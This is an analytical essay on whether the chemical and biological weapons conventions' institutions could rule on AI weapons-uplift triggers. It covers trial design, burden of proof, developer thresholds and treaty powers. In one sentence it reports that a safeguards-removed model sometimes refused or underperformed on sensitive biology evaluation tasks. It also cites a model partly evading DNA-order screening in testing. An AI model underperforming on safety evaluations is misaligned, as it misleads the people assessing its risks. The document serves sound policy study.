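# Could the institutions of the chemical and biological weapons conventions rule on AI weapons-uplift triggers?

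## The two weapons conventions and the idea of an uplift trigger

Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, 1972) covers disease-causing organisms and toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, 1993) covers poisonous chemicals. Nearly every state belongs to both. The CWC has a permanent organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with its own inspectors and laboratory. The BWC has an office of four people in Geneva.

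Neither treaty mentions artificial intelligence. They come up in debates about AI because some proposals for international limits on the most advanced ("frontier") models would stop training once a model gives too much help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Such a rule needs a body to decide whether a model has reached that point, and the two treaty regimes are the obvious places to look for one.

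### Uplift, triggers and halts

The usual word for this help is "uplift", meaning the added ability to make or use a weapon that a person or group gains from an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. A chatbot that repeats a fact from a library book gives no uplift to someone who could borrow the book. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the baseline at open documents, search engines and ordinary software, and counts only the ability gained beyond that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

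The same model can also give different users different amounts of uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting help and still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and turn the same information into a working capability. A state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, but a small gain could matter more in absolute terms because the programme has specialist staff and good laboratories.

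An uplift trigger is a stated level of uplift that obliges the parties to an agreement to act once someone finds that a model has reached it. Here the required action is a conditional halt, which stops frontier AI training only after that finding.

Suppose the parties agree to stop training once a model lets biology graduates with no laboratory experience finish a set of harmless stand-in tasks at least twice as often as similar graduates who have only the internet. A developer runs the trial with 50 people in each group. Eleven finish with the model and six without it, a ratio of 1.8, so the developer reports that the model is below the trigger. A critic then points out that two of the six had spent a summer working in a laboratory, and argues that they should have been excluded. Without them, the comparison is eleven in 50 against four in 48, a ratio of 2.6, so whether training has to stop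 depends on whether those two people were eligible for the trial.

No such halt agreement is in force. Most of the proposals would set a limit on the computation used in training, which is easier to measure than uplift. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 had already used. The proposal closest to an uplift trigger comes from Cass-Beggs and others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, describes it as an "unacceptable risk" threshold, above which development would stop until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Inspectors with the right access can count operations, but to measure risk or uplift somebody has to design a test, run it and interpret the result.

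At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 27 governments and the European Union took a step toward an uplift trigger by signing a statement that named meaningful assistance to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons as a possible severe risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the signatories also committed to agree on risk thresholds together. The statement did not oblige anyone to stop training, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories.

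For now, AI developers judge for themselves whether their models have met an uplift trigger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic's commitment to identify whether they "significantly help" people deploy weapons. "Meaningful" and "significantly" are open to interpretation, and the firm interpreting them would have to stop if it decided that its model had met the trigger.

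That is the basic case for an outside ruling, meaning a formal finding, by a body the parties have empowered, that a model has or has not met the trigger. The developer has paid for the training run and holds most of the evidence. Its government may want the economic and military lead the model could bring, and may also fear an attack the model makes easier. Rivals have mixed motives too. A firm or state that is behind gains from a finding that halts the leader's work, while one that has just finished its own best model may be happy for everyone to stop. Even if all these parties are honest, each may distrust the others' reading of the eleven and the six.

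### The chemical convention and its organisation

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, already took some of its principles from an arms control treaty, the CWC. The CWC is attractive as a model mostly because of its institutions and procedures.

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW three organs. One is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has one vote. It meets annually, reviews compliance, appoints the Director-General and elects the Executive Council. According to the Russian news agency TASS, its latest session opened in The Hague on 23 November 2026 and was the first under Director-General Sabrina Dallafior, who took office in July.

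The Executive Council runs the organisation's business between sessions, supervises the staff and takes up concerns about compliance. Its 41 member states serve two-year terms. Seats are divided by region: ten for Western European and other states, nine each for Africa and Asia, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. This weighting suits a treaty whose inspectors visit chemical plants, but it is not based on who trains AI models, although the United States and China would rank high on either measure.

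The third organ is the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out the treaty's verification work under the Director-General. Its officials may not take instructions from any government, and member states commit not to try to influence them.

Article VIII also provides for a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), which is separate from the three organs. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), both OPCW science staff, describe it in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*. Its 25 members come from universities, industry and government, serve in a personal capacity, and meet in The Hague at least once a year. The board reviews developments in science and technology that bear on the treaty, and the Director-General can set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. Clapham and Hotchkiss note that no other disarmament treaty requires such a board.

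The organisation has a strong record. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that member states had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of agent over 26 years. But that work differs from measuring what a novice gains from a piece of software, because stockpiles are physical things in known places that inspectors can weigh, sample and watch being destroyed.

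### What the biological convention has instead

The BWC has no implementing organisation. Its states parties act collectively through meetings. Review conferences, usually held every five years, examine how the treaty is working and take the main decisions. The ninth met in 2022 and the tenth is due in 2027. The ninth also set a programme for the years between, described in a background paper for a UN conference (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). Under this programme, states parties meet for three days each year, and a Working Group open to all of them meets for 15 days a year to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty.

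That Working Group is close to its deadline. After its August 2026 session it had five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December, before the annual meeting on 14 to 16 December. It is considering, among other things, a standing body to review science and technology for the treaty (the "science mechanism" below), which does not exist as of 4 December 2026. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, by NTI, a non-governmental organisation that takes part in the process, describes measurable progress on the mechanism in August, for instance on how often it would report.

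The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) is the closest thing the Biological Weapons Convention has to a secretariat. States parties created it in 2006 and raised its staff from three to four in 2022. It sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), but the treaty's members pay for it. The unit provides administrative support for meetings, encourages more states to join, helps countries implement the treaty, keeps a database of offers and requests for assistance, and handles governments' annual reports on their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Its mandate includes nothing like judging disputed claims.

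The chemical convention has inspectors and the BWC has none, largely because the BWC came first. Its drafters called their ban a "first possible step" towards one on chemical weapons, and settled for a duty to consult and a right to complain to the UN Security Council. Two decades later, negotiators built verification into the chemical convention. An attempt to add it to the BWC collapsed in 2001.

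### Four roles

The question of whether "the OPCW" or "the BWC" could rule on uplift combines several jobs that, in both regimes, belong to different people. In the hypothetical trial, an *adviser* would tell the parties what the science can support, such as whether 50 people in each group are enough to detect a doubling. A *fact-finder* would gather the evidence, including the raw results, the participants' work histories and perhaps access to the model to repeat the trial. A *decision-maker* would use the advice and evidence to rule on whether the model had met the trigger. An *enforcer* would make the halt happen or penalize a refusal.

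| Role | Who does it now for chemical weapons | Who does it now for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The Scientific Advisory Board | No standing body; the science mechanism is under negotiation |
| Fact-finder | The Technical Secretariat, with its inspectors and laboratory | No body of the treaty's own; the Security Council may investigate a complaint |
| Decision-maker | The Executive Council and the Conference | Each state for itself, before it complains; states parties together at their conferences |
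| Enforcer | Member states, on the recommendation of the Council or Conference; the Security Council in grave cases | The Security Council |

All of these entries concern existing work under the two treaties. None of the bodies is currently responsible for ruling on an AI model, and whether the treaties would allow them to do so is a separate legal question.

The roles are easy to confuse because the initials OPCW cover several of them. If the SAB reported that a model gave dangerous help with nerve agents, journalists would probably report that the OPCW had found the model dangerous. But the board only advises, so its report would not oblige anyone to stop anything unless the Council or the Conference acted on it and some agreement required a halt following their decision.

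Some parts of the OPCW are also more independent than others. SAB members serve as individuals and Secretariat staff answer to no government, so the advice and fact-finding have some protection from the interests described above. The Council and the Conference consist of governments, including those of the developers and their rivals. This arrangement is defensible, since states will more readily accept a burdensome decision from a body in which they have a vote. But it means the OPCW is most neutral in the advice and fact-finding that come before a ruling.

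Under Article VI of the BWC, a state party that "finds" another in breach may take the matter to the Security Council, so the complaining state makes the finding itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, the Security Council has never used its power to investigate such a complaint, and each of its five permanent members could veto an investigation.

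### Which agents fall under which treaty

The CWC covers toxic chemicals, which it defines as those that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through "chemical action on life processes". It covers the ingredients for making them as well. Sarin, mustard gas and chlorine all belong here. The BWC covers "microbial or other biological agents", so that anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus fall under it and not under the CWC.

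Toxins fall under both conventions because they are poisonous chemicals produced by living organisms. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the CWC lists two by name: ricin, from castor beans, and saxitoxin, from cyanobacteria. Synthetic copies are covered too. Toxins are a current issue at the OPCW. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* in autumn 2026, the British government alleged that Russia had "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine to poison Alexei Navalny in 2024. It also backed a proposal for a network of laboratories to analyse such substances.

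Both treaties define what they ban by purpose and do not limit the ban to a list, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. Under the CWC, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that suits that purpose. The BWC likewise bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that peaceful purposes cannot justify. The bans therefore already cover poisons that nobody has thought of yet, including any that an AI system designs. These definitions do not cover the AI model itself, because it is not a chemical or a biological agent.

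The division between the two conventions is awkward for an uplift trigger, because the same general-purpose model might help a novice to grow a bacterium (a matter for the BWC), make a nerve agent (the CWC) and extract ricin (both). The early evidence also leans towards biological weapons, and the BWC, unlike the CWC, has no inspectors to send to check a finding of uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed, but it cites one study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

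### Who belongs

The CWC has 193 states parties. The Wikipedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* lists four UN members that are not parties: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The BWC has 189 states parties, according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the BWC but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

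Nearly all the states that host leading AI developers belong to both treaties, including the United States and China, where most of those developers are, and the United Kingdom, France and the United Arab Emirates. Israel, which has its own AI industry and signed the Seoul statement, belongs to neither.

Membership in the conventions binds governments, which then have to bind the companies on their territory through national law. It would not make any state a party to a halt agreement, which states would have to negotiate and join separately. Far fewer might do so. If a dozen did, and asked the OPCW to rule for them, its Conference of the States Parties would still have 193 members, most of which have no frontier AI training to stop.

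## Turning an uplift trigger into a question that can be ruled on

An outside body would struggle to apply the Seoul statement's phrase "meaningful assistance". Before anyone could rule on a model, the parties would have to agree whose ability to measure, what to compare it with, which step towards a weapon to test, and how large a gain would require training to stop. They would also have to agree whether the model's safeguards are on during the test, and how sure the body must be before it rules.

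### Whose ability, and compared with what

Novices are the easiest people to test because there are plenty of them and a simple rule can decide who qualifies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people that excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Setting such a cut-off in advance would have prevented the dispute in the hypothetical trial above over the two participants who had spent summers in a laboratory.

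Uplift is harder to measure for trained scientists. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success at novel research is difficult to score. Uplift to a state programme is harder still to measure, because the body would have to know what the programme can already do, and no government is likely to tell it. In practice, a trigger that covers states would rest on tests with scientists and a guess about how the results would differ for a state programme.

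The choice of baseline can decide a case. Hong and colleagues gave their comparison group the ordinary internet and blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, but four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional AI use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date keeps the baseline from changing, although the internet of 2021 gets harder to recreate each year.

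For a halt agreement, a fixed baseline without AI seems clearly better than comparing each new model with the models people can already use. Suppose three models in a row each raise the success rate to 1.4 times what the previous one allowed. If each is compared only with the one before, none meets a trigger of "at least 2 times", even though together they raise the success rate to about 2.7 times its original level.

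### Which step, and how much

Testers have to use harmless tasks as stand-ins, because a direct test would mean letting volunteers try to make a weapon. Somebody then has to judge what success at those tasks implies about the ability to make one. Participants in the Hong trial grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain them.

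Computer-based tasks are cheaper and quicker to repeat, which would suit an outside body, but they are less direct evidence of the danger. They can also produce very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, found novices with AI models 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval lies above 2, so if the parties had written "at least 2 times" for tasks of this kind, the trigger would already have been met, and they would have little left to dispute except whether the tasks mattered.

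A ratio also causes problems when the baseline success rate is high or very low. In the Hong trial, 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, so no model could have doubled the rate. If only one novice in ten thousand would succeed without a model, a model that enabled one more would double the rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 policy, similarly complains that it is unclear whether OpenAI's threshold requires a model to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The parties could instead state the gain in percentage points, or require both a minimum ratio and a minimum gain in points. Either rule would be easy to apply once they had agreed on the figures, but choosing them would be a political decision about how much risk to accept.

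### Safeguards on or off

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block such requests. A test with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get today, and anyone with an account can run it. But the developer can change the filters at any time, which would make the finding out of date. The safeguards may also be less effective than hoped. In the study of computer-based tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible weapons uses despite the safeguards.

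With the safeguards off, a test measures what the training itself has produced, and this fits a rule that halts training. It also covers the case in which somebody steals the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's June safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt. (The two are one underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version with extra filters, and a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5.)

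Hong and colleagues tested models without their safety filters, and Anthropic and OpenAI both test versions with refusals removed. An outside body would need the developer to provide such a version. Even that version may not perform at its full ability. Anthropic found that its own had some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks, though it judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

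### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide today

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is its "High" level.

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | Anthropic, CB-2 | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
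| Baseline | None stated in the threshold | The rare specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Tools available in 2021 |
| Step | Making or obtaining a known weapon, and deploying it | Designing and deploying a new weapon, from end to end | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | "Meaningful" assistance that enables the user |
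| Who decides | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |

None of the three thresholds contains a number for the amount of help, but the tests used to assess them have numerical scores. For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two long virology planning tasks and counted a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.77 and 0.91. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. On a test of evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, it succeeded for two of ten pathogens, while even Anthropic's "low concern" mark required all ten.

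A body would have ruled that Mythos 5 was above the threshold if meeting one cut-off was enough, but below it if the model had to meet them all. Anthropic instead considered the scores alongside expert reviews and exercises, and wrote that it would class the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

CB-2 depends much more on judgement. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. But reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and often continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic has no formula for weighing these findings. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, and called this judgement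 "much less clear" than for earlier models.

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside body with access to these models could repeat the virology tests and compare the scores. To check the CB-2 conclusion, it would instead have to weigh the evidence afresh, and a second group of competent experts might well reach the opposite conclusion.

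The OPCW would start with the weaker set of tests, because uplift has been measured less thoroughly for chemical weapons than for biological ones. All of Anthropic's automated tests with cut-offs were biological. For chemical weapons, it relied on expert reviewers and on a trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemistry, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe.

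OpenAI's procedure also combines scores with judgement. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and its Safety Advisory Group then applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence and makes a recommendation. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High, a level that requires safeguards before release but allows training to continue. The next level, "Critical", includes models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The 2025 policy commits OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

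Developers can also change a trigger's wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company policies, CB-2 used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change to the present wording a clarification. That may be accurate, but the parties to a halt agreement would still want rules on who may clarify a trigger and whether a clarification applies to a model already under review.

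### A trigger of "at least 2 times" on real results

The Hong trial shows how a numerical trigger works when applied to actual data. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked through five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without instruction. The main preregistered question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

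Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If eleven people in the AI group had finished instead of four, the measured ratio would have been above 2. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate.

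Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model to get more information from the same participants. This gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This is probably the more informative figure, but the team chose the analysis after the trial. A body that accepts such analyses will soon receive competing ones from both sides, so it would do better to settle the method before anyone sees the results.

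Even when nobody disputes the measurements, the ruling can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the body accepts the estimate of 1.42, the trigger is "at least 2 times", and the body requires 95% confidence. If the states seeking a halt have to prove that uplift is at least 2, they fail because much of the interval lies below 2, and training continues. If the developer has to prove that uplift is below 2, it fails because the interval runs up to 2.62, and training stops.

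The required level of confidence (the standard of proof) matters as much as who has to reach it (the burden). If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies a chance of roughly 13% that the true uplift was 2 or more. This assumption comes close to reproducing the published 85.5%.

| Who must prove what | Confidence required | Ruling on the estimate of 1.42 |
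|---|---|---|
| States seeking a halt: uplift is at least 2 | 95% | Not reached, training continues |
| Developer: uplift is below 2 | 95% | Treated as reached, training stops |
| Developer: uplift is below 2 | 85% | Not reached, training continues |
| Either side | More likely than not | Not reached, training continues |

In the last row, the outcome is the same whoever carries the burden of proof. Who carries it determines the outcome only when the standard is demanding and the evidence is weak, and at present the evidence is usually weak.

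### Who should carry the burden

There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, who holds most of the evidence and can pay for more. A mistaken decision to continue might also be impossible to undo. Developers already place a similar burden on themselves. Anthropic's default for CB-1 is one example. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities for cyberattacks in a new model.

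The difficulty with using this default in a halt agreement is that a mistake would stop training. When Anthropic treats a model as CB-1, it adds filters, access controls and security, so a mistake costs it some money and inconveniences some biologists. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 records that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold then equivalent to CB-1, so an agreement that copied this approach would have halted training in 2025. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models available to participants in the Hong trial that summer, in which four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks.

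The burden of proof matters more when a trial is small. In the main result of the Hong trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, but a developer required to show with 95% confidence that uplift was below 2 would still have lost. With trials of this size, a halt is almost automatic if the developer bears the burden and very unlikely if the other side does.

A workable agreement would probably put the burden of proof on the developer, set the standard somewhat below 95%, and fix a minimum size for the trial. It would also help to allow a third answer, "not shown either way", which would lead to a larger test by a deadline. The parties would then have to decide whether training may continue until that test is done, which again depends on who bears the burden of proof.

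### How long a result lasts

The models in the Hong trial are now old. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the paper appeared in February 2026. According to METR, developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people more than a year. Britain's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, calls such studies the gold standard but says they are slow and expensive, and has designed written tasks as a substitute.

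How far an old result still counts depends on why the novices failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the research institute RAND went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the DNA assembly task, where models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The popular explanation for the failures was tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people pick up by practice and that a chatbot cannot easily pass on. The SecureBio and RAND analysis concluded that this was not the only barrier, according to a November 2026 summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If it were, a better chatbot might change little.

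Newer models could avoid giving wrong advice even if the novices were no more skilled. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models of late 2026 give little uplift, even if it was a fair test of the 2025 models. It may also have understated what the older models could do, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. The METR post suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each model. A ruling body would then rely on the faster tests most of the time and give every finding an expiry date.

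### What a ruling must contain

For a developer to obey a ruling, and for other governments to check it, the ruling would have to state:

1. The exact version of the model, the tools it had, and whether its safeguards were on. Anthropic ran its expert reviews and uplift trials on an earlier version of Mythos 5 than the final one, and did not compare the two directly.
2. Whether the finding concerns chemical weapons, biological weapons or both, and which step towards them the test represented.
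3. Who took part, who was excluded, and what the comparison group could use.
4. The size of the gain, in the unit the trigger uses, with its range of uncertainty. Any inference from the stand-in task to a real weapon belongs here too, labelled as a judgement and with the reasons for it.
5. Who carried the burden of proof, to what standard, and whether the trigger was reached, not reached or not shown either way.
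6. What the parties must now do, when the finding expires, and who may ask for a new one.

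## Whether the treaties give either body the power to rule

No body under either treaty has the power to rule on AI weapons-uplift triggers. The chemical convention comes closer, because its Conference can discuss new problems and assign work to the OPCW's staff. In 2018 it voted to give them a job that Russia said the treaty did not allow. The biological convention has no organ that could do such work. Even at the OPCW, a vote could produce at most a finding, and the duty to stop training would have to come from another source, most plausibly a separate agreement.

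### What the OPCW's organs may do

Under Article VIII of the CWC, the Conference may consider any matter within the convention's scope and must act to promote its object and purpose. An AI's help with making nerve agents very likely falls within that scope, so the Conference could debate an uplift test at its next session and adopt a recommendation on it. The Conference can also set up subsidiary organs, and the Secretariat must carry out any functions that the Conference or the Executive Council delegates to it.

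The Executive Council's powers over disputes are narrower, because they concern compliance. It consults the states involved and can recommend remedies to the Conference. The Secretariat tells it about any doubts that verification has not resolved. The International Peace Institute (2017) also says the Director-General has an inherent power to set up a fact-finding mission after serious allegations of chemical weapons use. Even if that is right, a worrying test result would not trigger this power, because it is not an allegation of use.

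The same article requires the Conference to direct the Director-General to establish the SAB, which helps the Director-General give specialised advice to the Conference, the Council and the states parties. The board's AI working group stayed within that advisory role. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that people can use AI tools "intentionally or unintentionally" in ways that undermine the convention. Its recommendations cover monitoring, outreach, verification, staff readiness and capacity building, but not ruling on models.

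### What the biological convention allows

The BWC grants even less power. Article V commits states to consult each other about problems, and Article XII provides for review conferences, which must take new scientific and technological developments into account. A review conference can record a shared understanding of what the treaty means and create meetings and staff posts, but only by consensus.

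The ISU depends on such decisions, and review conferences have renewed its mandate only for fixed periods, most recently until 2027. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed letting the unit continue until states decide otherwise and raising its staff from four to seven. The added staff would still have worked on training, databases, meeting support and similar tasks. The same draft proposed another working group, on compliance and verification, which would report by the Eleventh Review Conference, due in about 2032 on the usual five-year cycle.

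### Whether a high-uplift model is "assistance"

If training or releasing a dangerous model already breaks one of the treaties, states could use the existing procedures against it without a new mandate. The argument relies on the clauses that prohibit helping others acquire the banned weapons.

In Article I of the CWC, each state promises never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. Article VII requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the state itself may not do, including through criminal law. In Article III of the BWC, states promise not to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire biological weapons. Article IV requires them to "prohibit and prevent" the development and acquisition of such weapons on their territory.

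The case for applying these clauses to AI is that advice can be assistance. If a government chemist coached a terrorist through a synthesis by email, the government would breach Article I of the CWC even if it supplied no chemicals. A government that knowingly supplied a chatbot to do the same coaching could hardly defend itself by saying that software wrote the messages. Article I bans assistance "in any way", so it isn't limited to a fixed list of kinds of help, just as the general purpose criterion doesn't limit the ban on chemical weapons to a fixed list of poisons. Article VII extends the ban to companies. For biological weapons, the word "prevent" in Article IV of the BWC supports a related argument that a government fails to take the required measures if it knows a model on its territory gives high uplift and does nothing.

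The first obstacle is that, under the general law of state responsibility, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of that act. A developer with hundreds of millions of users knows that a few of them may want a weapon, but not which ones. If that were enough to count as assistance, every university that teaches organic chemistry would be assisting too. An uplift finding would only partly establish knowledge, because it would show what the model can do but not what any particular user intends.

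The US statute that implements the CWC also seems unlikely to cover a software company. It punishes people who "knowingly" assist a violation, and the Supreme Court has read it cautiously. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court declined to apply it to a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's doorknob, car door and mailbox, although its wording seemed to cover her.

The treaties bind states, but most developers are private companies. A state is responsible for a company's conduct if it directs that conduct. It may also have breached its own duty to pass and enforce laws. A state that has made assistance a crime has done most of what Article VII requires, even if a company then breaks the law.

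The BWC has a further gap because the assistance clause in Article III, on its face, covers help to states and international organisations but not to the lone novice whom uplift trials usually test. Review conferences have read Article III as covering recipients below the level of the state. That reading fits a shipment of bacteria better than a conversation with a chatbot, because a separate part of the article bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever".

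General-purpose tools raise another problem because both conventions protect the peaceful exchange of science. According to the BWC Working Group draft, six review conferences have noted that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge and technology for peaceful purposes. Three of them also called for controls to ensure that transfers go ahead only when the intended use is permitted. Although an exporter of fermentation tanks can ask the buyer what they are for, an AI developer cannot do this convincingly for every user, and nobody can do it once the model has been published for download.

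The argument is weakest for training, which is what a conditional halt would stop. While a model is in training and no outsider can use it, there is nobody to assist. The model itself is also not a weapon under either treaty. If a state trained a model in order to design its own chemical weapons, the training would be illegal as part of developing a weapon. That would depend on the state's purpose, not on whether the model turned out to be useful.

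The assistance argument therefore works when a government knowingly gives an unprotected model to someone seeking a weapon. It is doubtful for an ordinary commercial release and gives almost no support for stopping a training run.

### A trigger can be met without a breach

This matters less than it might seem, because a developer can meet a trigger without doing anything wrong. In the hypothetical trial, the developer would have to stop at a ratio of 2 or more, even if it and its government had kept every promise in both conventions. Similarly, a person can be quarantined without having broken any law.

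If rulings on AI triggers were kept separate from findings of treaty violation, a government could accept a ruling against one of its companies without admitting that it had violated a weapons ban. The ruling body would also not have to prove what anyone knew or intended, which is the weakest part of the assistance argument. It could consider only the model's abilities and the rules of the test.

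The conventions' existing dispute procedures begin with a concern about compliance. A state that used them to obtain an uplift ruling would have to accuse another state of breaching the treaty, and it could lose over the meaning of "assist" even if nobody disputed the test results. After a ruling, a state that let training continue would be breaking the halt agreement, but not necessarily the CWC or the BWC.

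### The vote of June 2018

The best precedent for giving the OPCW a new job concerns attribution, or naming whoever used a chemical weapon. From 2015, a joint OPCW and UN team set up by the Security Council did this for attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017, as Meier recounts in *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (2018). The OPCW still had a fact-finding mission for Syria, but its role was to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who had.

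Britain and ten other states then called a special session of the Conference. On 27 June 2018 it adopted OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which instructed the Secretariat to arrange to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The decision also allowed the Director-General to offer technical expertise to any state party that was investigating a possible attack on its own territory and wanted help identifying those responsible.

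OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records 82 votes for the decision and 24 against, after five attempts to amend it had failed. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, adds that 26 states abstained. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the decision needed 71 votes, two thirds of the 106 cast. It passed with the support of only 42% of the OPCW's 193 members. The United States, Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates voted for it, while China, Russia, India and South Africa voted against. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, were thus on opposite sides the last time the OPCW widened its mandate in this way. According to Meier, the OPCW had never before made such a radical change to its procedures by majority vote.

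Russia objected on legal grounds. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Kalamanov (2018) argued that the Conference has only the powers the treaty gives it, and that none of the OPCW's organs had a mandate to attribute violations. He said that adding one would require amending the convention under Article XV. He also argued that attribution is an important part of the power to coerce states, which belongs to the Security Council alone.

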